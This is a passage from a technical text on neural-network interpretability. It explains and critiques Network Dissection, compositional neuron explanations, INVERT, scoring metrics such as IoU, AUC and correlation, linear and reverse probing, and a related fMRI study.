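In the rater test described in the previous section, Bau and colleagues found that raters accepted 91% of the human descriptions of units in AlexNet's fifth layer and 71% of Network Dissection's labels. For each unit, the raters saw 15 images with the most active regions highlighted. They did not know whether a person or Network Dissection had produced the phrase.

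The gap depends on the type of concept. For objects, it was 90% against 75%. For scenes, Network Dissection did slightly better than people (86% against 81%), but for textures it did far worse (39% against 96%). The scene and texture figures are rough because they come from only 21 and 23 units.

The test leaves out the 62 of the layer's 256 units that had no valid human description, so it cannot measure how often Network Dissection labels units that people cannot make sense of.

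### Rotating the units

A good match between a neuron and a concept would mean little if random mixtures of neurons matched concepts just as often. Earlier research had suggested that they do, and Bau and colleagues took this as their default hypothesis.

In the rotation experiment described in the first section, a random rotation $Q$ of the units lowered the number of unique detectors by 80%. The researchers also tried partial rotations $Q^\alpha$, where $\alpha = 0$ leaves the units unchanged and $\alpha = 1$ is the full rotation, and found fewer detectors as the rotation grew. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and the other on ImageNet. The number of detectors dropped in both, but it dropped more in the scene network, which had more detectors before rotation.

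Batch normalisation, which rescales the activations at each layer during training, may have a similar effect. An AlexNet trained with it was slightly more accurate than the standard one (50.5% against 50.0%) but had significantly fewer detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the rescaling makes it easier for the network to rotate its representation as it learns.

The rotation experiment is strong evidence that AlexNet's neurons match concepts better than random directions do, but it doesn't show that they match concepts better than all other directions. A linear probe uses labels to choose its direction, and a sparse autoencoder learns its directions from the activations, so neither method's directions are random. Network Dissection also misses any concept that several units represent together. A network with more detectors than another may therefore encode more concepts,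 or it may encode the same concepts in directions more closely aligned with its neurons.

The rotated units also showed that judging units by their top images can be misleading. For one mixture of neurons that matched "head", the top images looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single neuron.

### Combining concepts

Many units respond to something that no single label covers. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extended Network Dissection to logical formulas. The mask for "water OR river" includes every pixel that has either label, and adding "AND NOT blue" removes the blue pixels. As before, the method scores a formula by the IoU between its mask and the unit's.

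Mu and Andreas used beam search because there are too many formulas to try. With the 1,105 concepts in their dataset and three ways to attach each new concept (OR, AND, and AND NOT), there are about 12 billion formulas of length three, counting different orders separately. The search scores all the single concepts, keeps the best ten, extends each with every other concept, keeps the best ten results, and repeats.

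Across the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Network Dissection had labelled one unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A longer formula for the same unit, which included pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields, had an IoU of 0.17. The unit seems to detect sports grounds in general.

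Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 randomly chosen units and their formulas. They judged that 88 units (69%) responded to a meaningful combination, while the other 31% responded to some unrelated things. Of the 88, 50 had formulas made of related words, and 10 detected a narrower version of a labelled concept, such as water that isn't blue. In the remaining 28, the words looked unrelated but the images had something in common. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" described a unit that detects vertical rails, for which Broden has no label.

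Some of the increase in IoU is automatic. Formulas with up to ten concepts include all the shorter ones, so raising the limit could never lower the best IoU found by an exhaustive search, even for a unit whose activity was noise. This makes it more important to choose a description on one set of images and score it on another, as Oikarinen and colleagues recommend.

Beam search can also miss the best formula. Suppose a unit is active on exactly the 100 pixels that are both "cat" and "white", while cats cover 1,000 pixels and white things cover 10,000. "Cat" alone has an IoU of 0.1 and "white" has 0.01. If ten other concepts score above 0.1, the search drops both and never tries "cat AND white", which would score 1. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed a search guaranteed to find the best formula under the usual restrictions on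 its form. They found that when the concepts overlapped, 10–40% of the formulas from beam search were not the best. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) also aims to maximise IoU.

A better match also doesn't always go with higher accuracy. The ResNet-18 tended to be more accurate on images that activated units with a high IoU (a correlation of 0.31). Mu and Andreas found a negative correlation (−0.60) in a language network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The units in that network that matched simple formulas had often learned shortcuts, such as responding to particular words.

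### Looking below the highest activations

Network Dissection and its extension to formulas both use only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, used k-means to divide each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges and searched for the three-concept formula that best matched each range. A faster search made this practical, taking less than two minutes per unit compared with over an hour for the original beam search.

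In the lowest range, they kept finding the same few labels, such as "black OR blue OR grey". They also found these labels in every range of untrained networks, so they treat them as the method's defaults for random activations. The table shows their results for the last layer of a ResNet-18.

| Activation range | Average IoU | Units with a default label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% |
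| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% |

The least meaningful labels have the highest IoU, probably because low activations and common colours both cover much of each image, so a large overlap is easy to get. An IoU of 0.27 in one activation range therefore does not indicate a better match than 0.09 in another, and an untrained network's score is a useful baseline.

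Above the lowest ranges, the labels often became more specific as activation increased. One unit responded to streets in increasingly specific settings. Another had unrelated labels in different ranges, including windmills, closets and amusement parks. Across all the ranges, La Rosa and colleagues found that about 85% of 128 units responded to unrelated concepts, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas had found for the highest activations. Both figures depend on the researchers' judgment of what counts as related, and the 85% figure also includes the ranges where default labels are common, so it doesn't show that 85% of units mix several clear concepts.

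### Scoring without masks

All of these methods need outlined concepts and units that produce maps. Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, introduced INVERT, which needs only a list of the concepts in each image. It reduces each unit to one number per image, usually by averaging its map, and then measures how well that number separates images with the concept from images without it:

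$$\text{AUC}(f, c) = \frac{\text{pairs in which the image with } c \text{ has the higher activation}}{\text{all pairs of one image with } c \text{ and one without}}$$

An AUC of 1 means every image with the concept activates the unit more than every image without it, and 0.5 is chance level. Bykov and colleagues use beam search to find formulas, as Mu and Andreas do.

Unlike IoU, AUC is directly linked to a standard statistical test, the Mann–Whitney test. The test gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the concept had no relation to the unit's activity. In one example, a poorly chosen label for a unit in a vision transformer had a p-value of 0.35, while INVERT's labels for the same unit all had p-values below 0.005.

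But the test is easy to pass. For an ImageNet class with 50 of the 50,000 validation images, an AUC of about 0.58 is significant at the 0.05 level that Bykov and colleagues use. INVERT also picks the best of many concepts, and with their 1,473 ImageNet labels, a unit with random activations would pass for about 74 on average. A significant result makes it less likely that a match is due to luck, but doesn't show that the match is close.

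Bykov and colleagues tested INVERT's accuracy on output units, whose concepts are known because each unit stands for a class. On three ImageNet classifiers, INVERT named 73–87% of the units correctly and Network Dissection 19–20%. This comparison puts Network Dissection at a disadvantage, because these output units produce a single number per image instead of a map, and the researchers had only bounding boxes to make masks from. On two networks that label individual pixels, the methods performed similarly, with 98.8% against 95.1% on one and 95.2% for both on the other.

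Concepts are easy to add to INVERT because it needs no masks. INVERT first labelled one ResNet-18 unit "African chameleon". Bykov and colleagues knew from earlier work that ImageNet networks can respond to Chinese watermarks, so they added 50 images with Chinese text and 50 with Latin text. INVERT then relabelled the unit "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. This unit contributes to the network's score for "carton", so the network was partly recognising cardboard boxes by the watermark.

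INVERT tends to choose narrow concepts. With no limit on concept size, the label with the highest AUC was typically a single ImageNet class. Researchers can set a minimum share of images that the concept must cover, but the broader labels then have lower AUCs, and AUC alone is not enough to determine which label describes the unit better. For one unit, "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck" covered 0.3% of the images and had an AUC of 0.96, while a formula for motor vehicles and public transport that excluded cars covered 1.6% and had an AUC of 0.82.

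### Why top images measure only recall

Oikarinen and colleagues address this problem by comparing the scores. In their NeuronEval framework, they describe 19 existing evaluation methods as functions of the same two lists, the activation vector $a_k$ and the concept vector $c_t$. The methods differ in which images they use, where the concept labels come from, whether each entry represents an image or a pixel, and which formula they use to compare the lists.

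They treat a description as a prediction of when the unit will be active. Recall is then the share of active images that show the concept, and precision is the share of images with the concept that activate the unit. For the imaginary unit that responds to pets, the six animal pictures from the first section give these scores:

| Score | "dog" | "cat" | "pet" | "animal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 2 of 3 (0.67) | 1 of 3 (0.33) | 3 of 3 (1) | 3 of 3 (1) |
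| Precision | 2 of 2 (1) | 1 of 1 (1) | 3 of 3 (1) | 3 of 6 (0.5) |
| IoU | 2 of 3 (0.67) | 1 of 3 (0.33) | 3 of 3 (1) | 3 of 6 (0.5) |

The correct description scores higher than all the others only under IoU, because recall alone cannot rule out "animal" and precision alone cannot rule out "dog" or "cat".

This matters because the most common test with human participants measures only recall. Researchers show raters the images that activate a unit most and ask whether a description fits. Let $B(a_k)$ be 1 for these images and 0 for the rest, and let $B(c_t)$ be 1 where most raters see the concept. The share of top images that fit the description is

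$$\frac{B(a_k) \cdot B(c_t)}{\lVert B(a_k) \rVert_1} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}.$$

The numerator counts active images with the concept, which are true positives ($TP$). The denominator counts all active images, which are the true positives plus the false negatives ($FN$), where the unit is active but the concept is absent. The score is therefore recall. The formula excludes images that don't activate the unit, so raters could mark the concept in all of them without changing the score.

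The raters who checked Network Dissection's labels made a rougher version of the same measurement, judging 15 top images as a group. They accepted 71% of the labels, which shows that the labels usually fit what activates the units most, but not that other images with the same concept activate them. Network Dissection's IoU score accounts for those images because it falls when a concept appears where the unit is inactive.

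### Two tests for a score

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the pets example into two general tests. Both take a unit and its correct concept, corrupt the concept labels, and check whether the score drops.

The missing-labels test changes each 1 in the concept vector to 0 with probability one half. The result resembles a description that is too specific, such as "dog" for a unit that responds to all pets. The extra-labels test changes randomly chosen 0s to 1s until the number of 1s roughly doubles, which resembles a description that is too general. A score passes a test if it drops by more than 0.001 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for over 90% of real units and over 90% of simulated units that match their concept perfectly.

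The researchers tested 18 scores on vision and language models. Five passed both tests:

- Pearson correlation;
- cosine similarity, which resembles correlation but doesn't subtract the averages first;
- AUPRC, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the cut-off for the concept changes;
- IoU;
- the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

IoU and F1 always rank descriptions in the same order, because $F1 = 2 \cdot \text{IoU} / (1 + \text{IoU})$.

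Random damage to labels might not resemble the errors in real descriptions, so the researchers repeated the tests on an ImageNet network with broader and narrower categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. The same five scores passed again.

### Rare concepts

Most of the failures occur when a concept is rare. The table scores a perfect unit, whose activation is 1 on the 50 images of one ImageNet class and 0 on the other 49,950 validation images. With the correct labels, every score is 1. The other columns show the scores when 25 of the labels are missing or when 50 wrong ones are added, with ties counting as half in the AUC.

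| Score | 25 labels missing | 50 extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.50 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.50 |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| AUPRC | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.9990 |
| AUC, predicting activity from the concept | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| AUC, predicting the concept from activity (INVERT) | 0.9998 | 0.75 |
| Mean activation difference | 0.9995 | 0.50 |

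The mean activation difference is the unit's average activation on images with the concept minus its average on all other images. When 25 of the 50 labels go missing, the images that are still labelled all activate the unit, so the first average stays at 1. The 25 unlabelled images join 49,950 images with no activation, which raises the second average from 0 to 0.0005. The score therefore falls only from 1 to 0.9995, although the labels now miss half of the images that activate the unit.

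INVERT's AUC fails for the same reason. It compares each labelled image with 49,975 others, only 25 of which also activate the unit. This is why INVERT is biased toward narrow concepts unless researchers set a minimum size. If the class made up half of the dataset, removing half of its labels would lower the AUC from 1 to 0.83, which the test would easily detect.

The other version of AUC treats the unit's activity as the truth and the concept as the prediction. It has the opposite weakness, because a description that is far too broad still looks nearly perfect when its 50 wrong labels are spread over 49,950 inactive images. IoU, F1 and AUPRC avoid both problems because they don't count the thousands of images where the concept is absent and the unit is inactive.

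Real units gave similar results. When labels were missing, IoU dropped for 94% of units and correlation for 99%, while INVERT's AUC dropped for only 53% and the mean activation difference for 60%. With extra labels, the other AUC dropped for 59% of units. These weaknesses matter most for sparse autoencoders, whose latents are usually active on very few images.

An otherwise good score can also fail because of the choice of images. Some studies calculate correlation on a sample made up of half a unit's top images and half random images. Correlation then fails the extra-labels test and behaves much like recall, because few of the random images show a rare concept without activating the unit.

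### Choosing among the scores that pass

Passing both tests is a minimum requirement. To compare the scores further, Oikarinen and colleagues used units with known concepts, mostly output units. They applied each score to every pairing of a unit with a description and measured how reliably it ranked the correct pairings highest, where 1 is perfect and random guessing is close to 0. Correlation did best with 0.88, followed by cosine similarity (0.87), AUPRC (0.84), and IoU and F1 (both 0.81). The mean activation difference reached 0.70 and recall 0.67.

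Correlation and cosine similarity may have an advantage because they use the full range of activations. IoU first uses a threshold to turn activations into ones and zeros, and no single threshold suits every unit. However, output units may differ from units in the middle of a network, where nobody knows which concept each unit encodes.

A score that fails a test can still be useful in some settings. Precision fails the missing-labels test but still reached 0.80, almost as high as IoU. On a network that predicts the bird attributes in CUB, INVERT's AUC reached 0.90, while IoU reached only 0.64. The attributes in such networks are usually common, since at least ten species must have each one, so AUC's problem with rare concepts probably mattered less.

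Cosine similarity has a different weakness. It can change when 1 is added to all of a unit's activations, even though this doesn't affect which images activate the unit most and the next layer can easily cancel it. For the pets unit, the activations become 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1. The cosine similarity with "pet" falls from 1 to 0.89, while the similarity with "animal" rises from 0.71 to 0.95, so the wrong description scores higher. On the bird network, the same change lowered cosine similarity's result from 0.90 to 0.04. Correlation stayed at 0.89 because it subtracts the average first. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore recommend correlation over cosine similarity.

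Recall remains popular with researchers who use human raters because it requires fewer labels. For a unit active on 0.5% of 50,000 images, recall requires labels for 250 images, while an exact correlation requires them for all 50,000.

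## Predicting concepts from features, and features from concepts

A linear probe reads the whole representation at once, so it can find concepts that scores for single units miss.

### The linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method to compare the layers of a network. On the frozen features $h_k$ of layer $k$, they train a classifier of the form

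$$\text{softmax}(W h_k + b).$$

$W$ holds one row of weights per class and $b$ one offset per class. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. This is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers because a probe measures a network without affecting it.

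The classifier must be simple because, as the first section explained, no layer can hold more information about an image than its pixels do. Formally, if $Y$ depends on $X$, and $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then $I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$, where $I$ is the mutual information. In Alain and Bengio's example, the raw bytes of a photograph of a lion contain everything needed to recognise the lion, but a person reading them could not do so quickly. A linear probe can do little of the recognition itself, so its accuracy indicates how much the network has already done.

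On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, probes for the 1,000 classes had an error of 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last, and the error fell at almost every step in between. Probes on the input image had an error of 99%. That figure probably exaggerates how hard it is to predict the classes from pixels, because the researchers averaged each channel over the whole image before probing. If they did the same with the input, the probe received only three numbers, the average red, green and blue.

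A probe can perform well even when the network has learned nothing. In a small network for handwritten digits, probes on untrained layers reached an error of 2%, compared with 8% on the pixels. Researchers therefore need an untrained network as a baseline. They also need to test the probe on new images, because a layer with many features can let even a linear classifier memorise its training set.

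Results also depend on where in the network the probe is applied. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) compares probes at different points within the final layer of a vision transformer with 307 million parameters. Average accuracy over 18 datasets was 66.0% at the layer's output and 68.2% just after its activation function.

### Why probe accuracies don't add up

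Most researchers want to compare whole representations, which requires combining the results for many concepts. The probe accuracies in *DINOv3* (2025), which introduces the successor to DINOv2, illustrate the difficulty of combining them.

| Network | Textures | Scenes | Bird species |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 87.2% | 81.1% | 92.4% |
| SigLIP | 87.7% | 85.1% | 90.3% |

SigLIP has the higher average over all three columns (87.7% against 86.9%), but DINOv3 is ahead without the scenes (89.8% against 89.0%). The data don't determine how much a point on scenes should count compared with a point on birds. Laina and colleagues add that a plain average ignores differences in task difficulty. It also counts overlapping concepts several times, since probes for "dog", "canine" and "animal" partly measure the same thing.

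Separate probes for individual concepts also reveal little about combinations. A network might group red apples together without encoding "red" or "apple" in general. Most combinations, such as "red apple", are too rare to train a probe for each one. If 5% of 50,000 images show something red and 1% show an apple, and the two are unrelated, only about 25 images show both.

### From labels to clusters

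Laina and colleagues reverse the direction of prediction to avoid both problems. Their method, quantized reverse probing, has four steps:

1. Run the images through the frozen network and rescale each feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then use k-means to sort the images into $K$ clusters. Call each image's cluster $G$.
2. Write all the labels of each image as one vector $L$ of zeros and ones.
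3. On 80% of the images, train a linear classifier that takes $L$ and gives a probability for each cluster. Part of this set serves to check the training.
4. On the other 20%, measure how well the classifier predicts the clusters.

One could instead predict the representation vector itself, but the average squared error would then depend on the vector's scale, which cluster numbers don't have. For example, doubling every feature would quadruple the error without changing what the network encodes.

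The quantity of interest is the mutual information between clusters and labels:

$$I(G; L) = H(G) - H(G \mid L).$$

The first term is the entropy of the clusters, $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, where $p_k$ is the share of images in cluster $k$. It measures how uncertain we are about an image's cluster before seeing any labels, and we can compute it by counting the images in each cluster. The second term is the uncertainty that remains once we know the labels. Computing it would require the true probability $p$ of each cluster for every combination of labels, but with thousands of labels, most combinations hardly ever occur.

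The classifier provides a substitute. Let $q$ be the probabilities it predicts. Its expected cross-entropy is

$$\mathbb{E}[-\ln q(G \mid L)] = H(G \mid L) + \mathbb{E}[\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)],$$

where the last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ is from $p$ and is never negative. The cross-entropy is therefore at least as large as the remaining uncertainty, and subtracting it gives a lower bound:

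$$I(G; L) \ge H(G) - \mathbb{E}[-\ln q(G \mid L)].$$

A better classifier brings the bound closer to the true value. The new images in step 4 are essential, because a classifier that has memorised its training images can have a cross-entropy on them below the true remaining uncertainty. The result would then be too high to be a valid bound.

To make scores easier to read, Laina and colleagues report normalised mutual information (NMI), multiplied by 100, between the clusters that the probe predicts and those that k-means found. The predictions depend only on the labels, so they cannot contain more information about the clusters than the labels do. With a thousand clusters, however, even random predictions would seem to share some information with the k-means clusters in a finite sample, so they also report a version that subtracts the agreement expected by chance.

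### An example with four clusters

Suppose a network sorts images of coloured shapes into four clusters of equal size: red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. Before we see any labels, our uncertainty about which cluster an image belongs to is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms.

| Labels available | Remaining uncertainty | Information | Share of $\ln 4$ |
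|---|---|---|---|
| None | $\ln 4$ | 0 | 0% |
| Shape | $\ln 2$ | $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ | 50% |
| Shape and colour | 0 | $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ | 100% |
| Shape and colour, but 10% of the shape labels are wrong | 0.33 | 1.06 | 77% |

Shape narrows the choice to two clusters, and colour then identifies the right one. A linear classifier can use both labels by giving each cluster $\alpha$ points if the colour matches and another $\alpha$ if the shape matches. For an image of a red square, the right cluster then gets $2\alpha$ points, two clusters get $\alpha$, and the blue circles get none. The cross-entropy is $2\ln(1 + e^{-\alpha})$, which is 0.013 for $\alpha = 5$ and approaches 0 as $\alpha$ grows.

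A linear probe for colour can still perform at chance, as in the first section's layout with the two red clusters diagonally opposite. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a probe, gives zero weights here because the layout is symmetric, even though a line that cuts off one red corner would classify 75% of the images correctly.

### Clusters that a linear reverse probe gets wrong

Laina and colleagues say that their method handles combinations of attributes naturally. This is true of combinations such as "red and square", but not of all combinations. Suppose there are only two clusters, one with red squares and blue circles, and the other with red circles and blue squares. The labels determine the cluster exactly, so the true information is $\ln 2$. Now let $r$ be 1 for red and $s$ be 1 for square, and let a positive value of $w_1 r + w_2 s + b$ mean the first cluster. Red squares and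 blue circles require

$$w_1 + w_2 + b > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad b > 0,$$

so $w_1 + w_2 + 2b$ must be positive. Red circles and blue squares require $w_1 + b < 0$ and $w_2 + b < 0$, so the same sum must be negative. No weights satisfy both conditions. With equally many images of each kind, the best linear classifier gives each cluster a probability of one half, and the bound is 0.

Adding a label for "red square" solves this case, but nobody can add a label for every combination. A low score can therefore mean that the labels predict the clusters in a way a linear probe cannot capture.

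A high score means that labels predict a cluster well, but its members may still not make sense together to a person. If one cluster contains all cats and all trucks, and another all dogs and all boats, a linear reverse probe predicts both perfectly, even though most people would struggle to see what a cat and a truck have in common. Human tests can show whether a cluster's members make sense together.

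### Labels from expert classifiers

The method needs many labels for each image. Laina and colleagues mainly used ImageNet, whose images have only one human label each, so they added labels from expert classifiers, models trained on other researchers' annotated datasets to recognise particular kinds of concept.

| Group | Source of the concepts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Open Images | 600 |
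| | COCO, countable objects | 91 |
| Scenes | Places-365, kinds of place | 365 |
| | SUN, scene attributes such as "enclosed area" | 102 |
| Materials | COCO, background regions such as grass | 91 |
| | MINC, materials such as brick | 23 |
| Textures | Describable Textures Dataset | 47 |
| | Colour names | 11 |
| Other | Presence of text | 1 |
| | Sentiment (positive, neutral, negative) | 3 |
| | Photographic style, chosen by CLIP | 9 |

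Most of these 1,343 concepts come from trained models, so their labels are pseudo-labels. Adding ImageNet's 1,000 classes gives the reverse probe 2,343 inputs. The method ignores location, so even models that outline objects contribute only one yes-or-no label per concept for each image.

Laina and colleagues argue that errors in these labels matter little compared with the noise in the relationship between concepts and clusters. Random errors lower the score, as in the last row of the shapes example, but systematic errors can raise it. Suppose a scene classifier mistakes white studio backgrounds for snow. If the network under test puts studio photographs in one cluster, the wrong label "snow" will help predict that cluster. Both models may be responding to the same superficial pattern, but the higher score would be read as a match with a human concept.

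Some of the expert classifiers also applied labels that don't suit the images. The texture classifier was trained on close-ups, and it assigned every ImageNet photograph exactly one of 47 textures. The researchers themselves found the sentiment classifier somewhat unreliable.

### How the ranking compares with linear accuracy

Laina and colleagues set $K$ to 1,000 and repeated the clustering five times for each network. All the networks were trained on ImageNet's images, the self-supervised ones without its labels. The table shows some of the results. "Linear accuracy" is the accuracy of an ordinary linear probe for ImageNet's classes, as reported by each method's developers.

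| Training method | Network | Linear accuracy | NMI | Clusters predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v1 | ResNet-50 | 60.6% | 55.9 | 34.4% |
| PCL-v2 | ResNet-50 | 67.6% | 68.9 | 53.7% |
| MoCo-v2, shorter training | ResNet-50 | 67.7% | 64.8 | 47.5% |
| OBoW | ResNet-50 | 73.8% | 71.5 | 57.3% |
| MoCo-v3 | ResNet-50 | 74.6% | 71.5 | 59.6% |
| DINO | ResNet-50 | 75.3% | 68.7 | 55.3% |
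| Supervised | ResNet-50 | – | 83.2 | 76.2% |
| MoCo-v3 | ViT-B | 76.7% | 79.1 | 70.5% |
| DINO | ViT-B | 78.2% | 81.5 | 73.0% |
| Supervised | ViT-B | – | 94.4 | 92.0% |

The two measures mostly agree, with some clear exceptions. PCL-v2 and MoCo-v2 have almost the same linear accuracy, but the labels predict PCL-v2's clusters much better than MoCo-v2's. Among the ResNet-50s, DINO ties for the highest linear accuracy but has a lower NMI than several others. Training DeepCluster-v2 for longer raised its linear accuracy from 74.3% to 75.2% but lowered its NMI from 70.9 to 69.4.

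The scores varied by only about 0.1 between clusterings, so the different starting points of k-means don't explain these gaps. Repeating the clustering doesn't measure variation between training runs, however, which could account for a gap of one point between two methods. The high scores of the supervised networks are partly circular, since the ImageNet classes they learned to predict are also inputs to the reverse probe.

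Methods that group images during training, such as PCL-v2 and DeepCluster-v2, tended to have a higher NMI than others with similar linear accuracy, so a test based on clusters might favour them. But Laina and colleagues point out that the two best methods on a ResNet-50, MoCo-v3 and OBoW, don't train with a clustering step like k-means. MoCo-v3 learns to tell images apart, and OBoW predicts which local visual patterns an image contains.

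### Which concepts the score comes from

Laina and colleagues trained one probe on the ImageNet labels alone and others on the labels plus one further group of concepts each, to see what each kind of concept adds.

| Training method | ImageNet labels only (NMI) | + objects | + scenes | + materials | + textures | + other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v1 | 47.7 | +2.7 | +2.9 | +2.9 | +1.0 | +0.2 |
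| MoCo-v2 | 57.4 | +2.4 | +2.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| OBoW | 64.7 | +2.8 | +1.8 | +2.1 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| MoCo-v3 | 67.7 | +1.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Scenes and materials added slightly more than objects did for MoCo-v1, but only objects added much for MoCo-v3. Although MoCo-v3 was trained without ImageNet's labels, its clusters were closer to ImageNet's classes than MoCo-v1's were, and depended less on scene or texture.

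ImageNet's classes alone therefore produce most of the result, reaching 85% of MoCo-v1's full NMI and 95% of MoCo-v3's. The ranking by "interpretability" largely reflects how well each network's clusters match ImageNet's classes, which helps explain why it resembles the ranking by linear accuracy.

The negative numbers in the table indicate how precise the method is. Adding labels cannot reduce the true information, so a loss of 0.4 must come from imperfect training or estimation, and a gain of that size is weak evidence that the added labels carry information.

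Laina and colleagues looked for pairs of clusters that the probe often confused when it had only ImageNet labels but could tell apart after they added a group of concepts. The probe's weights then showed which concepts it used to separate them. For example, two MoCo-v2 clusters both contained images labelled "French horn", but one showed people with the instrument. With object labels added, the probe could separate the two clusters by "person" and related concepts such as "human hand". ImageNet gives each image a single label, so a test that uses only those labels cannot detect the concept "person playing the French horn".

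Other pairs separated flying birds from perched ones, the inside of a building from the outside, and whole fruit from cut fruit. Two clusters with the label "hockey puck" looked entirely different, and labels for people and sports equipment accounted for the difference. Here the network's grouping arguably makes more sense than ImageNet's. Because the researchers selected pairs with a large drop in confusion, the examples show that such clusters exist but not how common they are.

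### How the score depends on the set-up

The score depends partly on the number of clusters, $K$, so scores for different values of $K$ are not comparable, even after normalisation. Suppose k-means splits each of the four shape clusters in two by lighting, which nobody has labelled. The information stays at $\ln 4$, but the total uncertainty rises to $\ln 8$, so the normalised score drops from 100% to 67%. If k-means instead makes only two clusters, one for squares and one for circles, the information falls to $\ln 2$ and the normalised score is 100% again.

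Laina and colleagues found that the ranking of methods changed little between 1,000 and 3,000 clusters. The exceptions were BYOL, which caught up with the best methods as $K$ grew, and PCL-v2, which fell behind.

The clustering method can matter more than the number of clusters. SCAN builds on MoCo's representation and learns to assign images to clusters itself. Its own clusters had an NMI of 73.8, while k-means on the same model's features gave 69.0. That gap is larger than the one between DINO and MoCo-v3 on a ResNet-50, so a low score may reflect k-means as much as the representation.

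The choice of vocabulary also limits the scores. When Laina and colleagues used the expert labels to predict ImageNet's human-made classes instead of a network's clusters, accuracy was only 46.8% and NMI was 64.2. People defined and named all of these classes, so a perfect measure of interpretability would give them the highest possible score. Without ImageNet's labels as inputs, the clusters of SeLa-v2, another self-supervised method, reached 47.6% accuracy and an NMI of 62.9. With this vocabulary, they were about as predictable as ImageNet's own classes.

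The researchers also tested four networks trained on ImageNet with scene photographs from Places-365. They clustered the networks' representations of these photographs and trained new reverse probes with the human scene labels as inputs. With 1,000 clusters, the NMI was between 54.8 and 58.3, about ten points or more below the values on ImageNet. DeepCluster-v2 ranked first and MoCo-v2 last on both datasets, while the middle two, SwAV and SeLa-v2, swapped places.

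A harder test applied the ImageNet clusters and probes, unchanged, to ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual positions and surroundings. The probes had only expert labels as inputs. Accuracy fell from 47.6% to 20.6% for SeLa-v2 and from 46.9% to 12.2% for OBoW. The experts may also make more mistakes on such photographs, so it is unclear how much of the drop is due to the representations.

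### Predicting brain activity from film labels

Neuroscientists had predicted responses from labels ten years earlier. In *A Continuous Semantic Space*, Huth, Nishimoto and colleagues (2012) showed two hours of film to five men in an fMRI scanner. The scanner tracks changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. One observer tagged each second of film with about four labels for the objects and actions in it. The researchers then used WordNet to add broader categories, so that a "wolf" also counted as a "canine" and a "mammal", for a total of 1,705 categories.

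A linear regression for each voxel predicted its activity from the categories that had been on screen four to eight seconds earlier, because blood flow responds slowly. The predicted response to a scene is the sum of the weights of the categories in it. Buildings, roads and vehicles had large positive weights in one voxel from an area known to respond to places, while birds and body parts had slightly negative ones.

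On new film clips, the predictions were significantly correlated with measured activity in 22% of voxels in the cortex, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Most of the relationships were weak, and the categories explained at least a fifth of the explainable variance in only 8% of voxels. But the combined predictions for 2,000 voxels identified which film segment a person had been watching with 76% accuracy, compared with 1.9% by chance.

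Adding WordNet's broader categories to the observer's labels let the model predict 10–20% more voxels, because rare categories could share data with related ones. For example, a "surgeon" appeared only four times in the films, so the model treated surgeons much like other people.

Huth and colleagues also point out that a voxel may seem to respond to "talking" when it responds to mouths, because the two nearly always appear together. A regression can separate them only with enough examples of one without the other. Reverse probes have the same weakness, and the weight of a single concept in a French horn cluster needs the same caution. The researchers guarded against one such confusion by including the total amount of motion in the regression, so that early visual areas' responses to movement would not be counted as responses to "fire" or "snow".

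### Probing current networks in both directions

The networks in the reverse-probing study all date from 2021 or earlier. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, tested newer ones, including DINOv3, in both directions. They used a program to draw 10,000 cartoon scenes in each of two styles, one underwater and one set in the Wild West. They therefore knew the exact positions of the four people and two animals in each scene, which they could describe with 12 numbers per scene.

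They measured success with $R^2$, the share of the variance that a linear prediction explains. From the features of a DINOv3 model of ViT-B size, the forward probe predicted the positions with an average $R^2$ of 0.88. In the reverse direction, they predicted the features $f(x)$ from the positions $z(x)$ without clustering them first:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - W z(x) - \mu \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - \mathbb{E} f(x) \rVert^2}.$$

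Dividing by the total variance removes the effect of scale that led Laina and colleagues to use clusters. The result was only 0.18.

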